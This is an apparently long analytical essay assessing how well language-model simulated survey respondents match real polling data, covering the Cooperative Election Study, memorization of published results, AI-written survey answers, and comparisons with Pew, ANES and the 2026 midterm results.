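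An item response model gives more extreme positions to people who take the same side more consistently. A Democrat who takes the liberal side on 22 of 30 questions gets a moderate position, while a simulated Democrat who takes it on all 30 gets an extreme one, even if neither feels strongly about any of the questions. The large gaps therefore show that simulated people take their party's side too consistently, but not necessarily that they hold extreme views.

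A small gap between the parties doesn't show that a model is good either, because a lot of randomness in the answers shrinks the gap. Granite 4 Tiny was the only model to understate the gap, by 25 percent, and it was also the worst at matching individual answers.

### Rare groups

Simulated respondents would be especially useful for groups that are hard to reach with an ordinary poll. Shor and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and concluded that its accuracy falls substantially for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. The last column below uses their draft's "majority" score, which appears to be the share of questions on which the model correctly predicted which side had the majority.

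| Group | Respondents | Average error | Correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10 points | 24 of 30 |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 17 points | 27 of 30 |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 21 points | 27 of 30 |
| White Independents | 3,803 | 17 points | 20 of 30 |
| Black Independents | 514 | 19 points | 25 of 30 |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29 points | 25 of 30 |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 27 points | 15 of 30 |

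GPT-3.5's average error was 27 points for Black Republicans, much larger than the 10 points for respondents overall. The error was slightly larger still for white Republicans, a group more than thirty times the size. GPT-3.5 was bad at predicting Republicans in general, and these figures don't show that it was worse at predicting rarer groups of Republicans.

Sampling noise explains very little of the 27 points. GPT-3.5's root-mean-square error for the group was 31.4 points, and removing a standard error of 4.5 points lowers it only to √(31.4² − 4.5²) = 31.1 points.

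Mistaken clicks could matter more in a group as small as Black Republicans. If 1 percent of the 1,682 Black Democrats had clicked "Republican" by mistake, and the two groups really differed by 60 points on a question, the survey's figure for Black Republicans would move by about 8 points, far less than 27 points.

The 2-point difference between Black and white Republicans is too small to interpret. The error for Black Republicans varied so much between questions that its average is uncertain by about 3 points.

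GPT-3.5's majority score for Black Republicans was no better than chance, which gives some support to Shor and colleagues' conclusion. But if Black Republicans are more evenly divided than white Republicans, their majorities are easier to get wrong. Errors were 2 to 4 points larger for Black Democrats and Independents than for white Democrats and Independents, which suggests a modest additional problem with race, although the difference in error between the parties is much larger.

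### The order of the facts in the prompt

The order in which a profile lists a respondent's traits shouldn't affect the model's answer. Shor and colleagues tested this by shuffling the demographic and ideological information for 200 respondents 100 times and recording the share of GPT-3.5's simulated respondents who supported each policy. The gap between the highest and lowest of the 100 results ranged from 6 points, for increasing border patrols, to 20 points, for an item on abortion in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life. The gap was at least 10 points on 13 of the 30 questions.

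These are differences between the most extreme of 100 runs, so a pollster who picked one order would usually see a smaller effect. The standard deviation averaged 2.1 points per question.

Some of this variation may have nothing to do with order. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If GPT-3.5 had a 90 percent chance of giving its usual answer for each of the 200 people, estimated support would have a standard deviation of

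√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) = 0.021,

or 2.1 points, without any change in the order. Running the same order 100 times would have measured this directly, but the draft reports no such control.

Order must still have had an effect on a few questions. When average support is *p*, independent random answers for 200 people can't produce a standard deviation above √(*p*(1 − *p*)/200). For the item on abortion in cases of rape, incest and danger to life, *p* was 0.306, so the limit is 3.3 points, but the actual standard deviation was 4.0. Three other items exceeded their limits: one on abortion to save the mother's life, one on background checks for gun buyers and one on mental health.

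More simulated respondents would average out the random variation in answers, but not the effect of an attribute order that all of them share. Reducing that effect would require averaging over several orders. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) instead uses one fixed order for its 31 attributes, with personal values always just before the question, and acknowledges that its results may partly reflect this arrangement. A fixed order makes runs comparable but biases them all in the same way.

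Shor and colleagues ran the shuffling test only on GPT-3.5, the oldest OpenAI model in their study, so the test doesn't show how sensitive current models are.

### Whether newer models do better

Shor and colleagues don't see the kind of improvement over time that would suggest these problems will go away on their own. Comparing older and newer versions of similar models in their tables supports this.

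| Older and newer version | Answers matched | Average error in support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GPT-5 mini | 69.9%, 70.5% | 10, 14 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.6%, not reported | 8, 9 points |
| Mistral Small 22B, 24B | 71.8%, 70.9% | 15, 10 points |
| Phi-3 14B, Phi-4 14B | 70.5%, 70.7% | 11, 12 points |
| OLMo 2 13B, OLMo 3.1 32B | 70.5%, 69.7% | 15, 14 points |
| Granite 3.2 8B, Granite 4 Small | 70.0%, 69.2% | 15, 13 points |
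| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 12B | 67.5%, 69.3% | 17, 14 points |

Only the Gemma models improved clearly on both measures. Gemini 3 Flash was about as accurate as its predecessor on overall support, but its median error rose from 12 to 20 points for Democrats and from 25 to 33 for Republicans.

The models in the table with names like "mini" and "Flash" are small, cheap versions, and Shor and colleagues didn't test any major company's strongest models. Their results show that newer cheap models are no better at this task, but leave open whether the strongest models are better.

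Results from later studies differ depending on what the model has to predict. Stronger models are clearly better at predicting population percentages. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, sixteen models predicted new polls as accurately as samples of between 7 and 49 respondents, and larger and higher-tier models generally did better. On an evenly divided question, those sample sizes correspond to errors of 19 and 7 points. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested 85 small models that differed mainly in how much computing was used to train them. Predictions of World Values Survey answers improved steadily with computing, though more slowly for groups with little presence in English web text.

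The evidence on individual people is closer to Shor and colleagues' view. Ahn and colleagues compared models on 18 studies with the same participants. After they removed each question's average, GPT-4.1's predictions had a squared correlation of 4.4 percent with people's answers, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models scored between 2.2 and 3.4 percent. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested whether answers to different questionnaires correlate in simulated people as they do in real ones. The newest of three Llama releases did worst on two of the paper's three measures. Bang and colleagues found that GPT-6.1-sol, the most advanced of their three models, exaggerated the role of party most.

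These results are compatible because a model can learn that 60 percent of Americans support a policy without getting better at predicting which Republicans support it. A short profile also contains limited information about a person's opinions, so a more capable model may not predict them much better.

### Starting from a few real answers

One remedy is to give the model more than a profile. *Whom to Query for What* describes a system that interviews some members of a group and uses their answers to predict everyone else's. It works in rounds:

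1. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B estimates which question would reduce uncertainty about the group most.
2. A second program, a graph neural network, links people to their traits and known answers. The system uses these links to sort people into clusters and picks the person at the center of each one.
3. Those people answer the question, and the network estimates the answers of everyone else.
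4. The real and estimated answers go into the next round.

The study used 30 support-or-oppose questions from the 2024 CES. It trained the system on respondents from the South and tested it on respondents from the West, with five questions per trial that the system did not use in its queries. When the system could query 10 percent of the group in each round, its accuracy was 17.1 percent higher than the best competing method's after one round and 12.6 percent higher after four. These gains are relative, so a 17.1 percent gain would raise an accuracy of 60 percent to about 70 percent.

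The absolute figures show where that accuracy comes from.

| Share of the group questioned per round | Accuracy, people chosen at random | Accuracy, people chosen by the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 30% | 78.4% | 79.0% |
| 50% | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| Everyone | 80.6% | 80.6% |

The system was right 76 percent of the time before anyone in the group had answered a question, using only their traits and what it had learned from Southern respondents. Asking everyone four questions added less than 5 percentage points, and choosing carefully whom to question added less than 1 point over choosing at random. Real answers helped far more for the tenth of people who were hardest to predict, raising accuracy from 48 percent with no answers to 78 percent when the system questioned half of the group. Some of that rise follows from how the study defines these people, as the ones whose own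 answers improve the predictions most.

The 76 percent is higher than any model's score in the 2021 test, but the two studies used different questions and respondents. The 2024 study also trained its system on CES answers, while Shor and colleagues used models without further training. The 2024 study scored individual answers, so it doesn't report how close its predicted group percentages were to the survey's.

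The sample is a larger concern, because only 3,326 of the survey's 60,000 respondents (5.5 percent) have complete data. If gaps occurred independently across the 30 questions and eight traits, each item would have to be missing for about 7 percent of people to leave so few. YouGov may have given some items to only part of the sample. If it chose that part at random, the loss from those items would do little harm.

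If respondents chose to skip the items, the 3,326 who remain are unusual. Someone who answers every policy question and also reports an income, a religion, a party and an ideology probably has firmer opinions than most people, and firmer opinions are easier to predict. Accuracy on the full CES would then be lower than reported. The survey's weights wouldn't fix this, because YouGov computed them for all 60,000 respondents. The test group is also small. If the West kept its usual share of the population, the group had about 800 people, so interviewing 10 percent of them means interviewing about 80.

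## Leaked answers and machine-written responses

A score against the CES is misleading if the model was trained on the survey's results, or if some respondents had a chatbot answer for them. A newer survey is less likely to be in the model's training data, but more likely to include answers written by chatbots.

### What a model could have read

The 2022 results came out in March 2023, and GPT-4o-mini's training text runs to October 2023. Gong and colleagues think that text is unlikely to have included the survey's percentages for demographic groups, but they can't rule it out because OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data. Shor and colleagues were instead concerned that their models might lack information about the survey period, so they picked 2021, the last year for which they were reasonably certain that all the models had training data. This choice also meant that most of the models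 could have been trained on the results.

The public data files probably help a model very little, since it would have to add up thousands of weighted rows to get a percentage. Tables and articles are a bigger risk because they print the percentages. The Cooperative Election Study posted results by group in October 2024, six months before it released the data file. When the file came out, *The Plateau Of The Religious Nones Continues*, by the political scientist Burge, discussed the share of Americans with no religion, and the National Catholic Register's *Post-Election Data Shows Nonreligious Population in US Has Plateaued* reported the finding to a wider audience. Burge's *Faith And Voting* uses the 2025 survey to put Trump's approval at 71 percent among white evangelicals, 57 percent among Latter-day Saints and 55 percent among white Catholics. A model trained on that column could repeat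 the three figures without being able to predict anything else about these groups.

Recall makes a model's error on a test lower than its error on new questions. Suppose a model has memorized the exact results for a fraction *r* of the test questions and is off by an average of *e* points on the others. Its average test error is (1 − *r*)*e*. If it has memorized 40 percent of the results and is off by an average of 10 points on the rest, its average test error is 6 points. It will still be off by an average of 10 points on new questions, which are the ones a pollster needs it to predict.

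Recall is useful in a tool that only has to be accurate, just as remembering last month's polls helps a human analyst. But such a tool is most accurate on questions that pollsters have already asked, and a pollster could look up the published results for those. Verasight makes this point about Trump's approval rating, on which thousands of polls are available.

Memorizing the CES is also worse than learning from polls in general, because a model that has memorized the CES reproduces the survey's errors and still gets a perfect score.

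### Signs of recall in the CES tests

Neither Gong and colleagues nor Shor and colleagues report a test for recall, although the title of Shor's draft mentions memory as a possible explanation. Their results still provide some evidence about recall.

GPT-4o-mini's direct predictions were too far off for it to have memorized tables for all twenty groups. Partial recall could still explain some of the advantage of direct prompting, because that method asks for percentages, which is how published tables present results. A remembered percentage is much less useful when the model has to give one person's answer at a time.

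GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so it can't have included the 2022 results. The model still ranked the ideological groups almost perfectly on support for a total abortion ban. The CES had included a question about such a ban since 2016, so the training data may have contained earlier results. The model did worst on the war in Ukraine, for which there were no earlier results.

GPT-3.5 probably wasn't trained on the 2021 results either, despite Shor and colleagues' reason for choosing that year. The Cooperative Election Study runs its odd-year surveys in November, two months after the model's training text ended. Yet GPT-3.5 matched respondents' answers almost as often as the much newer GPT-5 mini, and its estimates of overall support were closer to the survey's. If training on the 2021 results helped a lot, GPT-5 mini should have done clearly better. The comparison is only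 suggestive, because the two models differ in many other ways and both could have been trained on earlier surveys.

Gong and colleagues could have avoided the problem by using the 2023 CES. They write that there was no data release for that year, but RealClearReligion's *The Nones Have Hit a Ceiling* (2024) reports that a file with 25,400 respondents went online in early May 2024. GPT-4o-mini's training text ended before the interviews if they took place in November 2023, as is usual in odd years. The twenty cells would have averaged 1,270 people, which is enough for this purpose. However, odd-year surveys have fewer common questions.

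### Telling recall from inference

The simplest test uses a survey conducted after the model's training ended. An older model like GPT-4o-mini would still be a good choice for the 2024 CES, since it can't have been trained on that survey. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* used this design with current models on YouGov's polls from October and November 2026.

Testing a model on a later survey doesn't rule out recall of earlier ones, however. A model that has memorized the 2022 results will do well on most of the questions that were repeated in 2024. Researchers can check for this by using the previous survey's results as the baseline, or avoid it by using only new questions. The Cooperative Election Study's *Data Downloads* page has a searchable bank of common questions from 2008 to 2024, which shows whether a question has appeared in the survey before, but not whether other pollsters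 have asked it.

Verasight compared familiar and unfamiliar questions in its own polls. It gave GPT-5.4 the profiles of 1,000 simulated people, including their party, ideology and past vote.

| Question | Average error |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 points |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 points |
| Whether the military operation in Iran is a good use of tax money | 4.6 points |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 points |
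| Tradeoff between taxes, spending and the deficit | 11.0 points |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 points |

The strike took place after GPT-5.4's training, and the two most accurate predictions were on questions that pollsters ask constantly. That is what one would expect if the model relied on published polls. But Verasight also reports that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95 percent of the variation in people's answers to those two questions, so a model could predict the answers from those traits without having seen any polls. The Venezuela question, by contrast, asks what people had heard, which depends much less on party. DC statehood isn't a new issue, yet the error there was still large. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require questions that are as partisan as Trump's approval but that pollsters have never asked.

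Researchers can also change the wording of a question. In the CES item on renewable energy, for example, they could have electricity prices rise "a lot" instead of "a little" and see whether the model lowers its prediction or repeats the figure for the original wording. They would need human answers to both versions to judge whether the model lowers its prediction by the right amount. If a team gave each version to half of its 1,000 respondents, the difference between the halves would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the change in wording would have to move opinion by at least about 6 points to be useful.

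Researchers can also look for predictions that are suspiciously exact. Suppose a model infers its answers without recalling any published figures, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. About 8 percent of its predictions, or about 7 out of 84, would fall within half a point of the published figure. If 30 of them did, recall would be the most likely explanation. Having few exact matches wouldn't prove that the model hadn't seen the answers, because a model can learn roughly what a table contains without being able to reproduce it.

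### Registering predictions before the results come out

Predictions recorded before anyone publishes the results can't depend on those results. The CES timetable leaves several months for this.

| Survey | Interviews | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Autumn 2022 | March 2023 |
| 2023 | Autumn 2023 | May 2024 |
| 2024 | October to December 2024 | Some results in October 2024, full file in April 2025 |
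| 2025 | Planned for November 2025 | Due to teams in March 2026 |
| 2026 | October to December 2026 | Probably spring 2027 |

The 2025 dates come from the Cooperative Election Study's announcement. Burge has since published results from that survey, so it is no longer safe to use with models trained on text from after that publication. For 2026, the pre-election interviews are over, and the post-election interviews normally continue through December. The spring 2027 date is a guess based on earlier years. If it is right, researchers still have a few months to register predictions, but they should first check whether the team has posted early results, as it did in 2024.

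The questions become available even earlier. The *Call for Proposals* from Duke University's Social Science Research Institute for the 2026 survey warned that the common questionnaire wouldn't be final by its May 4 deadline. On June 29, Merolla (2026) sent drafts of both common questionnaires to a public mailing list in *Call for Proposals CES 2026* and said the survey instrument was due in mid-July. Anyone on the list could have given a model nearly final questions three months before the first interview.

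A registered test should specify the model version, prompts, questions, groups, survey weight and scoring formula. Otherwise a researcher could try several prompts after the release and report the one that fit best. Team questions would also work well, because the teams can keep their 2025 data private. But a team's 1,000 respondents are enough to test predictions only for the nation or large groups, not for twenty small cells.

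Web search would spoil a test of inference even before the CES data are released. The Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of October 23–26 asked 1,440 registered voters about the direction of the country, satisfaction with democracy and their vote for Congress. YouGov was also conducting the CES that month. A model with search could copy the poll's figures and score well on similar CES questions, partly because the two surveys are likely to share biases. After the release, it could download the CES file and calculate the answers.

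Search is a reasonable feature in a polling tool, and a registered test can score the model with and without it. But when Verasight added current news to the prompts, most answers got worse because the model applied the national picture to every simulated person, which made their answers converge. Another version had the model research each question and estimate the national percentages, then moved the simulated result halfway toward that estimate. This helped, especially on recent events, but any accuracy that comes from published polls in this way isn't evidence of the model's ability to simulate people.

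### Answers written by AI

Researchers have run the main tests on the 2021 and 2022 CES. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, after that year's pre-election interviews, so few if any respondents could have used it to answer the issue questions in either survey. ChatGPT was available to respondents from 2023 onward.

The most direct evidence on how often people use AI to answer questions comes from a different platform. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) surveyed 2,500 workers on an online research platform, and one in eight said they had used AI on a study. It also linked ChatGPT histories donated by weekly users to the platform's records of 712,930 submissions. Of these users, 68 percent had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1 percent of submissions involved it, and that share did not detectably increase over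 more than three years. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions.

Half of the assisted submissions involved bounded responses, such as choosing from a list, which is the format of the CES issue questions. If CES respondents behaved the same way, about 0.5 percent of them, or 300 out of 60,000, would use ChatGPT on such questions, but the rate on YouGov's panel could be quite different. ChatGPT histories don't show the use of other chatbots or of programs that fill in surveys automatically, and people who rely on AI to cheat may be less willing to donate their histories.

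Platforms do little to discourage the practice. Guntuku found that workers almost always got paid for AI-assisted submissions, even when the instructions prohibited AI, and that the platform's AI detector covered only open-ended answers.

Screening for fake respondents of any kind is also unreliable. *Pew finds no simple way to remove bogus respondents from online polls* describes a November 2024 Pew study of 11,114 adults that tested attention checks, an automated prescreening service and matching to voter files. Mercer (2026) reports in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but no single method solved the problem.

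The CES methodology page says completed interviews go through "quality controls" before matching, but doesn't mention a check for AI-generated responses. The survey's links to voter files offer some protection, since an invented person is unlikely to match a real voter's record, but they can't detect a real voter who pastes the questions into a chatbot.

AI-written answers help a model's score by moving the survey toward what models predict. Let *h* be the support for a policy among people who answer for themselves, *g* the support in AI-written answers, and *a* the share of respondents who use AI. If those respondents would otherwise have answered like everyone else, the survey shows

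*s* = (1 − *a*)*h* + *ag*.

Suppose true support is *h*, AI-written answers show support of *g*, and a share *a* of the survey's responses are AI-written. A model that predicts *g* is off by *g* − *h*, but its measured error is only (1 − *a*)(*g* − *h*). If true support is 60 percent and AI-written answers show 80 percent, the model is off by 20 points, but its measured error is 20(1 − *a*) points.

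| Respondents using AI | Survey result | Error of a model predicting 58% | Error of a model predicting 60% | Error of a model predicting 63% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 2.0 points | 0 points | 3.0 points |
| 1% | 60.2% | 2.2 points | 0.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 5% | 61.0% | 3.0 points | 1.0 point | 2.0 points |
| 10% | 62.0% | 4.0 points | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |

If 1 percent of responses are machine-written, the effect is negligible. At 5 percent, the model that predicted 63 percent scores better than the one that predicted 58 percent, although its prediction is further from the truth. At 10 percent, it also scores better than the model that was exactly right. Registering predictions in advance doesn't prevent this, because the error is in the survey itself.

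Tests on individual respondents have a similar problem. If a model matches 72 percent of people's own answers and 95 percent of AI-written ones, its score rises to 72.2 percent when 1 percent of the answers are AI-written and 74.3 percent when 10 percent are.

The effect of machine-written responses on comparisons between groups depends on how the chatbots answer. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and give some answers almost unanimously. Similar answers in the CES would widen the gaps between its groups and make a model that stereotypes them look more accurate. Verasight's system instead put both Democrats and Republicans too close to an even split, so the direction of the bias probably varies with the model and the prompt.

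## What other surveys and election results show

When a model's prediction disagrees with the CES, the model or the survey may be wrong. Comparing the prediction with surveys that recruit people differently can help show which, and official election results answer a few questions directly.

### Surveys that recruit at random

The two best-known alternatives are the ANES and the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Both recruit by home address. Pew selects from a list of all US home addresses, so nobody can volunteer. ANES's *2024 Time Series Study* interviewed 5,521 eligible voters before the election and 4,964 of them again afterwards. It conducted 966 of the first interviews face to face, while everyone in the CES answers online. Another 2,171 of its respondents had taken part in 2016 and 2020, so researchers can follow the same people through three presidential elections.

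Pew's panel members answer surveys more often. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes a survey of 9,750 people in late May and early June, which 87 percent of invited members answered. The rate falls to 3 percent after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it, so Pew, like AP VoteCast, relies on the small share of people willing to take part.

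| | CES | ANES | Pew's panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Mostly opt-in, matched to census records | Random home addresses | Random home addresses |
| Respondents | 60,000 in election years | 5,521 in 2024 | 9,750 in the larger 2026 survey |
| Average size of twenty groups | 3,000 | 276 | 488 |
| Most useful for | Small groups, states, many policy proposals | Change over decades, the same people over time | National opinion on current subjects |

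Random recruitment is expensive. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, reports that the cost of high-quality polling has risen rapidly, leaving fewer such polls relative to cheap opt-in ones. Randomly recruited surveys such as the ANES and Pew's also have smaller samples than the CES, which limits what researchers can test. If Black Republicans were as common in these surveys as in the 2021 CES, the ANES would have about 38 and Pew's larger survey about 67. The margins of error would be 16 and 12 points, even before accounting for weighting. These surveys are therefore better for checking the CES's national figures than for replacing its figures for small groups.

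Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, found that ChatGPT's average answers were close to those in the 2016–2020 ANES, but that its answers varied less than people's. Gong and colleagues found the same reduced variation on the CES when GPT-4o-mini simulated individuals, so the CES's use of YouGov's opt-in panel can't be the cause. Bisbee and colleagues also got significantly different results from the same prompt over three months, so a score can go out of date even when the survey and the prompt stay the same.

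### Pew's test of digital twins

In September 2026, Pew published a test of *digital twins*, simulated respondents that a model plays using profile information about people. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pew has a stake in the question because it runs a human panel and considers speaking to the public essential to measuring opinion.

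Pew found larger errors for Republicans, as Shor and colleagues did on the CES. Pew also found exaggerated group differences and near-unanimous answers, which fit the partisan stereotyping in Shor and colleagues' results. Since Pew recruits its panel at random, these problems are unlikely to come from the people who join YouGov's panel.

The CES gives less support to the finding about Black adults. GPT-4o-mini was about equally accurate for white and non-white groups, and GPT-3.5's errors were only modestly larger for Black Democrats and Independents than for white ones. Gong and colleagues' broad non-white category may have masked errors about Black adults. Pew's headline results concern simulated individuals, so they don't test Gong and colleagues' main finding that asking for percentages works better than simulating individuals.

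Errors are often largest for Republicans, but Verasight found larger errors for Democrats when it compared its own simulated people with its human polls. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. For the whole sample it was 6.6 points, because errors about the parties partly canceled in the total, as they did on the CES.

### Candidates' popularity in 2024

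Some models also do badly when asked directly for percentages. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared five polls from July to October 2024 with predictions from nine model configurations, some of which had web search. Another team had collected the predictions by querying the models almost daily during the campaign. The prompt asked what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll that they had a favorable or unfavorable opinion of a candidate.

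All nine configurations overestimated Kamala Harris's popularity. The polls showed a nearly even split, but the median prediction was about 60 percent favorable, 10 to 15 points higher. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well above 80 percent. Web search didn't consistently improve accuracy, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo was among the closest to the polls. Errors for Donald Trump were smaller, usually 5 to 10 points.

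Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models' training data included a decade of news coverage of Trump but much less about Harris as a presidential candidate. This resembles GPT-3.5's failure on the war in Ukraine, where it also lacked recent information. Some models refused to answer, and Claude 3 Haiku gave usable predictions for Trump but not for Harris. The models that answered may be the ones most likely to give a confident number, so the results may not represent all models.

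Whether the models' Trump predictions appear biased for or against him can depend on the survey used for comparison. ABC News/Ipsos and Quinnipiac both polled from August 23 to 27. The predictions were roughly 10 to 15 points above the ABC News/Ipsos result and 5 to 8 points below Quinnipiac's, so the two polls must have differed by about 15 points or more. ABC News/Ipsos interviewed adults online, while Quinnipiac interviewed likely voters by phone.

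The finding for Harris is better supported because the predictions were too high compared with all five polls. But the prompt was about people who vote, while three of the polls covered all adults, who may be less likely to have an opinion of a candidate. That difference could explain part of a 10-point error, though not predictions above 80 percent.

### The 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms made it possible to test models on results that could not have been in their training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports forecasts for 14 Senate races. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits if simulations do badly, but it finalized its forecasts five weeks before the election and so couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

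Verasight adjusted a table of 21 million population cells to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification, then drew 1,000 simulated people per state from it. GPT-6-sol estimated the probability that each person would vote for each candidate. Verasight used preliminary election returns to compare the forecasts with polling averages from the same day.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
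|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error in the Republicans' favor | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error after removing that average | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row follows from the first two, since √(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0. About half of the polls' advantage therefore came from a smaller lean toward Republicans across all the races. Because the 14 races shared one national political climate, that lean is closer to one observation than to 14. A difference of one correctly predicted winner is also weak evidence.

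An 8.3-point error in the margin between two candidates is an error of about 4 points in each candidate's share. That is smaller than most models' errors on CES issue questions, but the election task was easier because the simulated population already matched the 2024 vote, so GPT-6-sol had to predict only what had changed since then. Simulating more voters probably wouldn't have helped much. In Verasight's earlier test, increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

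Most group differences among Verasight's simulated voters were in the right direction but too small, whereas Pew found differences that were too large. This may be because Verasight used each person's probabilities instead of a single most likely answer. The errors were largest for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, whose votes are harder to infer from party or past vote.

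Another simulation overestimated the Democrats' lead in the national House vote. In *Polling Without People*, an article in *PS: Political Science & Politics*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave simulated voters biographies, memories of major events and, for some, exposure to news. The model then answered as each voter when asked whether they would vote and for whom. After adjusting the answers with MRP, Jonaitis and colleagues estimated a Democratic lead of 18.7 points. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) put the actual lead at about 14 points, based on the votes counted by mid-November.

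| Source | Democratic lead | Difference from 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated voters | 18.7 points | 4.7 too high |
| Polling average cited by Jonaitis and colleagues | 8.7 points | 5.3 too low |
| Morris's final poll, with Verasight | 12 points | 2 too low |

Jonaitis and colleagues describe the simulation as biased to the left because its estimate was 10 points above the polling average. But the simulation was slightly closer to the election result than the polling average was. The polls' error was about as large as the CES's error in October 2024. One national estimate can come close by luck, so this doesn't establish that the simulation was better than polling, but it does show that treating a poll as the truth is risky.

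Human polls also varied greatly in accuracy. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five pollsters' final surveys in six close Senate races. The average error in the margin ranged from 2.1 points for *The New York Times*/Siena to 7.15 for Emerson. YouGov, which conducts the CES, missed by an average of 3.98 points in the five races it polled. These figures aren't directly comparable with Verasight's because Stevenson used average absolute errors and surveys taken closer to the election. Still, a simulation that is more accurate than one pollster may be much less accurate than another.

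### Measuring opinion and forecasting votes

*Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026) distinguishes measurements from forecasts. A forecast predicts a definite number, such as a candidate's vote count, and a forecaster can use any method that works, even one that doesn't involve surveying anyone. A measurement has to correspond to something that already exists. Recht considers public opinion a "fuzzy psychological aggregate" and doubts that researchers have a satisfactory account of what a survey percentage represents. He asks whether the people or the simulations were right in Pew's comparison of the two.

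Survey error could explain small differences between simulated and surveyed answers. It is a less plausible explanation for Pew's finding that some simulated answers were nearly unanimous, because those answers could be correct only if the survey had missed almost everyone who disagreed.

A language model can forecast the percentage of CES respondents who choose "support," and the forecast can be scored against the exact figure in the data file. It is uncertain how well that figure reflects what the public thinks. An election does not have this uncertainty about the vote itself, because the official count is the number being forecast.

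An election result depends on turnout as well as opinion. Suppose adults are evenly split between the two parties, but 60 percent of Democrats vote and only 50 percent of Republicans do. The Democrats win by about 9 points. A model that predicts every adult's preference correctly but assumes equal turnout will forecast a tie, missing the margin by those 9 points.

Morris thinks turnout explains most of the polls' miss in 2026. In Morris's September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favored the Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the actual result. The final poll found that 9 percent of the Trump voters in this group now backed the Democrats, compared with 7 percent in the Voter Poll, a separate survey of the electorate. The similarity between these two figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because Verasight conducts Morris's polls and is also a main supplier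 of data to the Voter Poll. Morris acknowledges that the analysis can't rule out every kind of nonresponse. But the turnout explanation fits Dimock's view that surveys are well suited to measuring attitudes, while predicting who will vote is always imperfect.

Predicting answers to CES issue questions doesn't require a turnout forecast, so a model could predict elections badly and still predict opinions well. A model could also predict votes well and opinions badly, because a person's party is a much better guide to their vote than to their views on importing prescription drugs. Verasight cites a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues in which simulated ANES respondents matched real people's vote choices 90 percent of the time. In the CES test by Shor and colleagues, the best model matched 72 percent of answers on issues.

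*AI polls are fake polls*, an article on Nate Silver's website, objects to simulated polls however accurate they are, arguing that a poll's main purpose is to gather new data, while a simulation only processes existing information. By Recht's account, the contrast is less sharp, since pollsters also use models to adjust their samples. The difference still matters when opinion changes. Morris's poll could detect Trump voters switching sides because those voters answered it, while a simulation has to infer the change from earlier information. Pew Research Center accepts that AI may eventually imitate people's answers more accurately, but maintains that the point of polling is to ask real people.

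Elections test few questions, and the results of many races are correlated. The CES covers dozens of issues, so it can show that a model predicts opinion well on abortion but not on foreign policy. Verasight has also generated simulated answers to several questions from the unpublished 2026 CES. When the survey data come out, researchers will be able to compare the system's errors on that autumn's votes with its errors on the CES questions.
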